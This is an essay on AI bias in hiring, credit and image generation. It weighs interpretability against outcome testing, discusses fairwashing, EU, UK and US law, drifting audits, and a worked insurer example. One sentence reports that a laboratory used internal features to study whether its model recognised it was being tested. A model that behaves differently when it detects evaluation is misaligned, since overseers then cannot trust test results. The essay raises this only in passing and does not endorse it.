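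A developer who misjudges what counts as bias can make a harmful change to a model. For example, hateful language differs depending on the group it targets, and a detector that accounts for those differences can be more accurate and fairer. If a developer removed everything specific to a group, the detector might keep only the patterns that work for the majority.

An explanation is therefore evidence about whether a difference is justified, and someone still has to say what would justify it.

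### Repairs for untested cases and the duty to look

A practical argument for explanation is that a test covers only the cases it includes, but a single internal cause may produce bias in many others. Removing that cause should also reduce bias in untested cases. Deck and colleagues found several articles that make the general claim that explanation helps to reduce unfairness.

The best evidence that a repair based on an explanation will carry over to new cases is Karvonen and Marks's edit, which worked on real résumés as well as artificial scenarios. But this argument assumes that the bias has one shared cause, which can be false, and a change of format alone disrupted Nguyen and Tan's edit for university admissions. Repairs based on explanations therefore need as much testing on new cases as any other repair.

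If looking inside a model can help at all, developers may have a duty to do it. Anyone who sells a product that could hurt people should take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Bias in language models is foreseeable, since researchers have documented it for years, and examining the weights is a reasonable precaution for a company that has them.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Businesses Have a Moral Duty to Explain How Algorithms Make Decisions* (2021) reports that two of the university's researchers, Tae Wan Kim and Bryan Routledge, defend a moral right to know how companies' algorithms make decisions. This right concerns what companies tell people. It differs from a duty to look for bias, which a developer could fulfil without telling anyone what it found.

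The weak premise is that examining the weights is a reasonable precaution. Whether it is reasonable depends on how much work a method takes and how much it is likely to reveal. Counterfactual pairs take little work to test and have exposed many biases, so a careful developer would start there and use internal methods when the pairs reveal a gap that nobody understands. If only developers who have the tools must examine the weights, a company can avoid the duty by not building the tools. It makes more sense to base the duty on who controls the weights and how many people the model affects. A developer who finds a bias and can't repair it still has a reason to warn customers or rule out some uses.

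### Testing outcomes instead

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, makes the most developed case for turning from explanations to outcomes. She argues that we want explanations of automated decisions because we want fair treatment, control over our lives and protection from wider social harm. The explanations that would provide these are often unavailable, but we can observe how the decisions affect people. Since unjust results are reason enough to act, she concludes that we should evaluate the results.

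The second step needs the most defence. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that her lack of a long loan history made the difference to its decision. She may reasonably ask why loan history matters. It might indicate responsible borrowing, or it might just go along with being rich, in which case using it could entrench inequality. She is asking for a reason, and Taylor doubts that a model has reasons in the way a loan officer does. The bank could give its own reasons instead, but banks often keep those secret. Taylor compares the shift towards outcomes with Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which defines it by what women face rather than by what a misogynist feels.

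Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, applies a similar argument to discrimination. As Buijsman summarises her view, statistics on outcomes are enough to identify a bias, and developers can correct it without an interpretable model. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare to support a general right to explanation.

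For detecting bias, research on generative models supports the case against relying on explanations. Comparing outputs revealed most of the known gaps in hiring, salary advice and pictures. Even the finding that models leave religion out of their reasoning depended on seeing their decisions change.

Buijsman answers the objection by arguing that a model's accuracy differs from the quality of the final decision, which usually involves a person. In one experiment he cites, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time, because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. This is a good argument against testing the model alone, but it leaves Taylor's position mostly intact because she can test the decisions that people and the model make together.

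Two other replies are more damaging, and the first concerns individuals. An applicant sees a single decision and can't run an outcome test on it, so outcome testing protects her only if somebody else collects thousands of cases and acts on them. She may also want to dispute the reasoning, which, as Buijsman points out, people can do without disputing the facts. Equal average results across groups also don't help an applicant whose own result depended on her name.

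The other reply is that outcome tests can miss biases that appear only under conditions their designers left out, such as the realistic details that exposed the hiring gaps in Karvonen and Marks's study. An explanation that reveals an unexpected influence can help an auditor decide what to test next, even if it proves nothing by itself.

### Vague claims about fairness

Some critics object to the promises researchers make about explanation methods rather than to the methods themselves. Anyone who claims that a method improves fairness should be able to say which kind of fairness it serves and how. Deck and colleagues examined 175 articles, sorted their claims about fairness into seven types, and concluded that many of the claims were vague, lacked a moral basis or went beyond what the methods could do.

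| What explanation supposedly does | An objection |
|---|---|
| Achieves fairness in general | A fully transparent system can still be unfair |
| Helps people report on fairness | A protected attribute can act through proxies |
| Helps people find the sources of unfairness | The answer depends on an unstated definition of fairness |
| Helps people reduce unfairness | Removing differences between groups can favour the majority |
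| Informs people's judgment of fairness | A company can provide misleading explanations |
| Makes systems seem fairer | A system can seem less fair once people understand its bias |
| Helps people apply their own idea of fairness | A false impression can lead them to reject correct advice |

The literature search dates from September 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, so the articles probably concern mostly classifiers. The criticism still applies to newer work. For example, "sparse autoencoders make models fairer" is too vague to test, and a testable version would be "this edit reduces the racial gap in interview rates for these prompts." The obvious reply to the criticism is that researchers can correct vague claims. Deck and colleagues themselves recommend naming the method, the kind of fairness, how the method leads to it, and who benefits. A follow-up, *Mapping the Potential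 of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Fairness* (Deck, Schomäcker and Speith, 2024), separates eight aims and discusses how explanation might help with each.

### Making an unfair system look fair

An explanation can also conceal a bias. A company that has to explain its model will prefer an explanation that makes the model look good. Several explanations may fit the model almost equally well, and outsiders usually see only the one the company chose. A requirement to explain could therefore protect unfair systems. In 2019, Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues warned of this form of fairwashing. Their method looks for a simple set of rules that closely matches the model's decisions but is less biased, and presents those rules as the explanation. Unlike the attack on LIME and SHAP, it doesn't tamper with the model.

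Imagine a model that selects 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. A simple rule might agree with the model except that it rejects ten of the selected men and accepts ten of the rejected women. It would match 180 of the 200 decisions, or 90%, and select 50 people from each group. With two groups of equal size, the largest selection gap that such a rule can hide completely is

hidden gap = 2 × (1 − agreement)

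A rule that agreed with the model 94% of the time could therefore hide a gap of 12 percentage points, about as large as the biggest that Karvonen and Marks found. Whether a simple rule can do this depends on the data, but high agreement isn't enough to show that an explanation accurately reflects the model's bias.

Deck and colleagues mention newer methods that may resist manipulation, but they want more evidence that these are reliable. A simpler defence is to compare the explanation with the model's decisions separately for each group. In the example, all the disagreements about men are in one direction and all those about women are in the other. However, an auditor who has the decisions can calculate the gap directly, without the explanation. Fairwashing is thus a strong argument against accepting a company's explanation in place of data on outcomes, but it doesn't count against explanations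 that independent investigators produce themselves.

### Trust without better judgment

Even an honest explanation may do harm if it makes people more confident in a system without helping them notice its mistakes. The evidence for this is mixed, and much of it concerns reliance on AI advice in general.

People are poor at adjusting their trust in a model to its accuracy. In a study that Buijsman describes, participants told that a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, and those told it was 60% accurate still agreed 75% of the time. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job candidates with AI help. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system did worse overall than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they made less effort. In another experiment, consultants who used GPT-4 on business problems gave answers 23% worse than those of consultants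 without it, and a short training session made the decline larger.

Explanations have often failed to help. Buijsman cites several experiments in which scores for each input's importance, or examples of what would have changed the output, hardly improved people's decisions. Participants also became no better at predicting what the system would do. He concludes that these explanations didn't produce understanding, so the experiments don't show what real understanding would achieve. That is a fair reading, but it also leaves little reason to rely on the most common kinds of explanation as safeguards.

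Other designs did better. In two studies, explanations that made the answer easier to check reduced excessive reliance. In a third, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. When the chatbot became less accurate, those who saw only answers kept relying on it as before. Explanations seemed to reduce this problem.

Results on perceived fairness are less reassuring. Deck and colleagues quote a study in which people tended to consider the system fair when the decision was favourable, with almost any style of explanation. In another, perceived fairness fell when an explanation helped people understand a biased distribution, which is the effect a good explanation should have.

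In a 2024 experiment by Jakob Schoeffer, Maria De-Arteaga and Niklas Kühl, people used AI advice to identify occupations from short biographies. Explanations that highlighted gendered words led people to override the advice, while those that highlighted words related to the job led them to follow it. Neither kind of explanation helped them tell good advice from bad. A language model's written reasons for a hiring decision nearly always concern the job, so they may well lead people to follow the model's advice.

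### Repairing a system that nobody should use

Some systems would be wrong to use even if they treated every group alike. Explaining and repairing such a system takes attention and money, and a successful repair may make the system look acceptable. Work on explanation could therefore distract people from asking whether to use the system at all. Vredenburgh herself warns that explanations should not distract from more fundamental changes to institutions.

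Buijsman mentions software that assigns a criminality score to a face. It could do well on a technical test, but expert knowledge gives no reason to think facial structure indicates criminality, so equal scores for all groups would not make it legitimate. Similarly, Ahsan and Wallace had a model predict whether patients would become belligerent. Switching off a feature for race might reduce the racial gap in those predictions, but a hospital would still have to decide whether it should make them.

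The cause of a bias may also lie largely outside the model. Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, argue that some outputs must be explained by social structures as well as by the model. For example, identifying the attention heads that connect "nurse" with "she" does not explain why most nurses are women.

But investigating a model can also produce the reason for abandoning it. If an analysis shows that a screening tool relies mainly on polished English, an employer may decide to stop using it. Another option, which Buijsman suggests, is to avoid systems whose output is close to the final decision. People could then use an opaque model for support and still explain the decision without referring to the model. For example, a recruiter might use a language model to find missing documents in an application, but not to rank the applicants.

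### Stories and pictures

Arguments about hiring and loans do not apply straightforwardly to generated stories and images. Vredenburgh limits her right to explanation to high-stakes decisions in institutions that people can't avoid. Someone who asks for a picture of a chief executive and gets a man can ask again or use another program, and has no adverse decision to appeal. The people most affected may be women who see many such pictures over the years. They typically never used the generator, so an explanation attached to each picture would not reach them. There may be exceptions, such as a school that requires pupils to read AI-written stories.

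Taylor's account fits this kind of harm better because she treats social harm as a property of whole systems. In one of her examples, a video site recommends a conspiracy theory. The explanation that the video resembles others the viewer has watched seems harmless, but a more detailed one, that people who watch conspiracy theories are especially likely to keep watching, reveals a reason for concern. The explanation of a stereotyped picture also needs the right level of detail. "Most of the training pictures showed men" could apply to a model that copies the imbalance in its data or one that exaggerates it, and only the second has made the imbalance worse.

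The case for outcome testing is in one way stronger here, because the bias is visible in the pictures. But someone who says only outcomes matter still has to measure the effects on viewers, and counting the men and women in the pictures doesn't do that.

The arguments from accountability and the duty of care carry over best to generative models, because neither requires that a particular person receive a decision. A company whose generator supplies millions of pictures should be able to say what mix of people it aimed to show, how it tried to achieve this and what went wrong. It can publish a single account of this for everyone.

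### Labelling people in order to count them

Most of this work, whether it explains outputs or only tests them, requires sorting people into groups. An employer can't calculate a racial gap in selection rates without information about race, and studies of image models depend on such labels too. Refusing to label anyone would leave bias in place and make many biases impossible to measure.

Labelling people also carries risks, because an inferred label may be wrong or may reveal something a person chose not to disclose. Either a fairness auditor or an advertiser could use a probe that infers users' gender from a model's activations. For real applicants, it is usually better to ask for voluntary self-descriptions, keep the answers from the people making decisions, and publish only totals. Editing tools can also be misused. *Noise Out, Bias In* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) shows that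 the same kind of steering that reduces bias can also add it.

Whoever chooses the categories also decides which biases a repair can address. A developer who measures only race and gender will miss bias against disabled people. The people who built the dataset or the classifier often make these choices. Vredenburgh's argument that people need a say in the rules that govern them is a good reason to consult the affected groups before choosing the categories.

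Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann raise a deeper objection, which Deck and colleagues recount. Testing with a counterfactual pair assumes that an investigator can change sex while keeping everything else the same. Yet many of the things the investigator keeps the same, or treats as mere effects of sex, are part of what it means socially to be a woman or a man. For example, changing the name on a résumé from Emily to Greg leaves a five-year break to raise children in place. The pair can usefully show how a model responds to the name, but a hiring model that penalised career breaks could treat both versions of every résumé alike and still reject far more women than men.

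## How explanation fits into law, audits and everyday practice

A hiring model that penalises career breaks may be unlawful even if it treats the male and female versions of every résumé alike. A rule that looks neutral can be illegal if it puts one group at a disadvantage without good enough reason, which European and British lawyers call indirect discrimination and American lawyers call disparate impact. A claimant can usually start such a case with figures on outcomes, without showing what happens inside the model.

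Explanation matters later, when an organisation has to justify its rule or give reasons to a person it rejected. None of the main laws expressly requires a company to trace a bias to attention heads or features.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of these, including AI used in employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

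Under Article 10 of the Act, providers of high-risk systems must check their data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. Providers are the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. Tracing outputs to training examples could help, but the Act doesn't require it. A provider could check its data carefully and still miss a bias. In OLMo 3, for example, word counts in the post-training data did not account for the model's shift towards female characters.

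Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output. The system's instructions must cover any technical features that help explain its output and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups. An internal explanation would be useful here but is optional.

Under Article 86, someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on a high-risk system can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A list of attention heads would not help a rejected job applicant, but the employer's explanation still has to be true. Models' stated reasons often leave out what changed the decision, so the employer needs another way to check them.

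It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system are among the postponed sections.

People already have a related right under EU data protection law when a significant decision is fully automated. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. Saying how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula would not be. A company that claims the information is a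 trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or court, which then decides how much to disclose.

The court's suggestion amounts to a counterfactual test, which requires only the ability to query the model. The test does not require an internal explanation, though one might help a company confirm which principles its model applied.

### Sensitive data and a supplier's duty to help

EU law normally restricts the use of data on race, which a company would need to measure a racial gap among real applicants. The EU's amendment added Article 4a, which allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias and synthetic or anonymised data would not be adequate. The provider must restrict access to the data, must not share it and must delete it once it has corrected the bias. Deployers and developers of other AI systems may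 use the same exception, but the article does not oblige them to look for bias.

The amendment also strengthened Article 25, which applies from December 2027. A company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model must have a written agreement with the supplier on the information and technical access it will receive, and breaches can lead to fines. The text doesn't specify whether access includes weights or activations. When a company turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, the original provider need not help if it has clearly ruled out that use. An employer that violates a supplier's terms by using a general chatbot to screen résumés could therefore take on a provider's duties with no right to the supplier's help.

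Regulators have stronger powers. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can order companies under its supervision to provide access to their AI systems and explain them. It supervises, among others, companies that build AI systems on their own general-purpose models. This power is the closest the Act comes to requiring an internal explanation, but the AI Office would have to decide what kind of explanation to demand.

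### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Equality Act 2010 bans indirect discrimination, so outcomes and their justification matter most there too. An explanation of the model's internals might support an employer's defence, but the law doesn't require one.

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, called for a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. The committee found that people often don't know that AI is affecting their rights, and that it is unclear why systems produce the results they do. It heard, for example, that prisoners are profiled in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people.

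The committee's complaint most relevant to explanation is that developers are too free to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less able to identify risks. This is true of bias inside a model, which a deployer can't examine without the weights. The committee wants responsibility to rest with those best able to prevent harm. A law based on that principle would give developers a stronger reason to investigate their models, but the report is only a recommendation to the government.

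### The United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers disparate impact in employment. In April 2024, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* explained how federal agencies would apply existing laws to automated systems. It named opacity as one source of discrimination, since even a developer may not be able to tell whether an opaque system is fair.

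A year later, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. But an executive order can't repeal Title VII, and private lawsuits remain possible. In September 2026, the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states stated in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that disparate-impact liability remains enforceable, and that neither the President nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress.

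In a Title VII case, an employer can defend a practice that has a disparate impact by showing that the job requires it. The claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the employer as well. Internal explanation could weaken the employer's defence by showing that a gap came from something irrelevant to the job. It could also help find an edit that removes the gap without making the model less useful, which might count as a less discriminatory alternative. However, Title VII bans adjusting the results of employment tests on the basis of race or sex, and it is an open question how that ban applies to an edit inside a model.

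Lenders have the clearest duty to explain their decisions. According to the 2024 statement, they must give accurate and specific reasons when they refuse credit, even when they use a complex model. The law doesn't require a particular technical method, but a plausible reason that didn't affect the decision would not meet this standard.

State and city rules mostly concern outcomes, notice and records, and none of the three described here requires an explanation of how a model works internally. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell workers when they use it. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep records of automated decisions for four years and make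 bias testing relevant to their defence against discrimination claims.

How far a supplier shares an employer's liability is also unsettled. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Dunham (2026) describes a lawsuit by Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker who says that companies using Workday's screening software passed him over for more than 100 jobs. The judge has ruled that Workday can count as an employer under federal law because it does screening its clients would otherwise do themselves, but the ruling does not release those clients from liability.

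### How a biased tool can pass an audit

American regulators often check for disparate impact with the four-fifths rule:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

A ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation if the difference is also statistically significant. The result depends heavily on which decisions an auditor counts together, as this invented example shows.

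| Job | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Warehouse | 50 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.83 |
| Both together | 110 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 0.91 |

The tool fails for finance jobs but passes when an auditor combines the two.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in the records of 4.2 million real applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The employers all used pymetrics, a company that scored applicants on how they played online games. The games did not involve a generative model, but the same arithmetic applies to any screening tool.

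Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But American guidelines call for assessing each job separately. When the researchers did this and corrected for the large number of tests, 10.6% of positions failed the rule for Black applicants and 5.3% failed it for Asian applicants. The positions that failed for each group received 25.9% of applications from Black applicants and 14.7% of those from Asian applicants. About 40,800 more of these applications would have been recommended at the selection rate of the most favoured group.

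Even grouping positions by occupation hid most of the failures. Only architecture and engineering had ratios below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. The official example for New York's audits appears to combine data from different positions and employers, so a tool could pass the city's audit and still fail the federal standard for individual jobs.

These figures may understate the problem, because only 40% of applicants reported their race and the researchers left out positions with too few of these applicants. They had no independent measure of applicants' ability and couldn't tell whether a less discriminatory model was available, so the results do not prove that any employer broke the law. If an explanation showed that a few game scores produced most of the gap for a finance job, the employer could ask whether the job requires the abilities those scores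 measure.

Shared software can also cause the same person to be rejected everywhere they apply, which no single employer's audit would reveal. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation for any of them, more than chance would produce. In a simulation, applicants had to apply to 25 positions to reduce the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

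### How an audit goes out of date

A sound audit of a rented model can still become outdated within the year that New York City accepts it. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) ran the same audit three times over 13 months, in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. Models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and, from the second round, Anthropic decided whether to invest in a start-up and how much. The 216 founder profiles differed only in name, pronouns and university. They covered two genders, six origin groups with three names for each gender, and three pairs of universities, such as Harvard and the University of Utah. Each model assessed each profile 25 times, and the last round repeated this for six start-ups, bringing the total to 248,400 calls.

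Women and founders from the elite universities each received more money on average in all 16 runs with the original start-up. In the last round, the preference for elite universities was statistically significant for 33 of the 36 combinations of model and start-up, and the three exceptions all involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. University is not a protected attribute, and an investor might defend this preference. The study was designed to find out how long a measured effect lasts.

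A year later, only one of the four original models, GPT-4.1, was still available to the study under the same name. The table shows some of its effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the amounts. Positive numbers mean more money for the named group.

| Effect in GPT-4.1 | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
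| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French rather than White American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese rather than American university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |

With identical prompts, the nine effects tested changed significantly as a group between the first two rounds (p = 0.005), which is the main evidence that bias changed under an unchanged model name. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because no single effect changed significantly under the stricter test that allowed for differences between names. The French result, for instance, depends on six names. The 2025 records also lack confirmation of which model answered. Each 2026 model had only one repeat run with the same start-up, so the normal variation between runs is uncertain.

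The disappearance of models is a more certain problem. Google and Mistral had retired two of the original models, and Together AI had removed DeepSeek's from the service the study used. The replacements still favored elite universities, but the preference could take a different form. With DeepSeek's newer model, the gap in the share of founders funded grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. The gap in the amounts given to funded founders fell from €30,435 to €9,403, so an auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported an improvement.

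Customers can't count on much warning before a model changes. Facchini examined the suppliers' documents and found no contract that guaranteed a stable model. Stated notice periods ranged from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral each promised six months but gave three for models in the study. OpenAI also states that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter a model's output. In October 2026, Google began answering requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash and disclosed the switch in its changelog.

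Facchini proposes either auditing families of models or making suppliers identify the exact version in every response. Auditing a family makes sense if the direction of a bias persists, but whether a model meets a legal threshold such as four fifths depends on the size of the bias, which varied a good deal between models here.

An internal explanation can go out of date in the same way, as may have happened to the explanation of the us-versus-them circuits in Llama-2 after further training. A company that runs its own copy of an open model can at least decide when to change it.

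### What laboratories report about bias

AI laboratories publish system cards, reports on a new model's abilities and risks. The 2025 cards for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 reported results on the BBQ bias benchmark but didn't trace them to a cause inside the model. Claude Opus 4 answered "unknown" to nearly all the ambiguous questions, so its low bias score on them reveals little. An employer can't use these results to predict how a model will treat two applicants for a particular job.

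Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes work on the model's internal features. Anthropic used them to investigate whether the model recognised that it was being tested, not to look for social bias. A laboratory that can do this could use the same tools to examine hiring decisions for bias, and customers could ask for the results.

### One company's hiring model

An insurer might use a rented language model to decide which applicants a recruiter sees. The table compares what the insurer can do with that model to what it could do if it ran an open model itself.

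| Step | With the weights | With rented access |
|---|---|---|
| Define the harm | Yes | Yes |
| Test counterfactual pairs | Yes | Yes |
| Explain by changing the prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Trace the output to training data | Only with the data as well | No |
| Examine or edit activations | Yes | No |
| Repair the prompt or the process | Yes | Yes |
| Retest the same model | Yes | Only while the supplier offers it |
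| Record the exact version | Yes | Only what the supplier discloses |
| Monitor for changes | Yes | Yes, but they may come without warning |
| Offer redress | Yes | Yes |

The insurer first defines the harm as a qualified person missing an interview. It decides to examine each job separately and to compare selection rates among real applicants as well as counterfactual pairs, since pairs alone would miss a penalty for career breaks. It writes down what result would make it stop using the model.

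It then tests 1,000 pairs of résumés for each of two jobs. The résumés in each pair differ in the applicant's name and in whether the applicant belongs to a men's or women's rugby club. For claims analysts, 53% of the male versions and 48% of the female versions pass. Only the man passes in 90 pairs and only the woman in 40, a statistically significant difference (McNemar statistic 18.5). The impact ratio is 0.91, so a check based on the four-fifths rule would have missed this difference. For call handlers, only the man passes in 45 pairs and only the woman in 55, which could easily be chance.

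To explain the gap, the insurer removes parts of the analysts' résumés. When it removes the names, the gap falls from 5 points to 2, and when it also removes the clubs, the gap disappears. The club is therefore acting as a proxy for gender. The model's written reasons mention only experience, so they don't explain the gap. If the insurer had the model's weights, it could also calculate a gender direction and check whether moving both versions to the midpoint closes the gap. As a customer, it can only ask the supplier to run this test.

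Hiding names and clubs would remove the problem in these test résumés, but real ones contain signals that nobody has listed. The insurer instead has the model extract job-related facts, such as years of claims experience, and applies a published rule to them, which also makes decisions easier to explain. The model could still extract facts less accurately for some groups, so the new process needs its own test.

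The insurer retests with new résumés, using the same kind of protocol as for any other repair. This time, out of 1,000 pairs, only the man passes in 30 and only the woman in 27. The insurer also checks the rule against real applicants, because requiring unbroken experience would bring back the penalty for career breaks.

Its records include the date, the prompt, the settings, the results for each job and the model name returned with every response. They also give the reasons for the rule and the alternatives it rejected, which it may need to justify the process in court. The recorded model name is not complete proof of what produced a response, since a supplier can change how it runs a model without changing the name.

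The insurer reruns the test on the 1,000 pairs every month, and whenever it changes the prompt or the supplier announces a replacement model. With about 57 flips per test, changes in the gap smaller than roughly 2 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. Three months' notice of a model's retirement may leave little time to test and repair its successor, so the insurer keeps a second model tested and ready.

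For redress, the insurer tells applicants that it uses AI, gives the main reasons for a rejection on request and offers a review by a recruiter who hasn't seen the result. It also owes a remedy to the women it rejected for analyst jobs before the repair. It can rerun each of their applications through the old process several times, with and without signals of gender, and offer a new review to those whose result changes. It has to do the reruns before the supplier retires the model, because it doesn't hold the weights.
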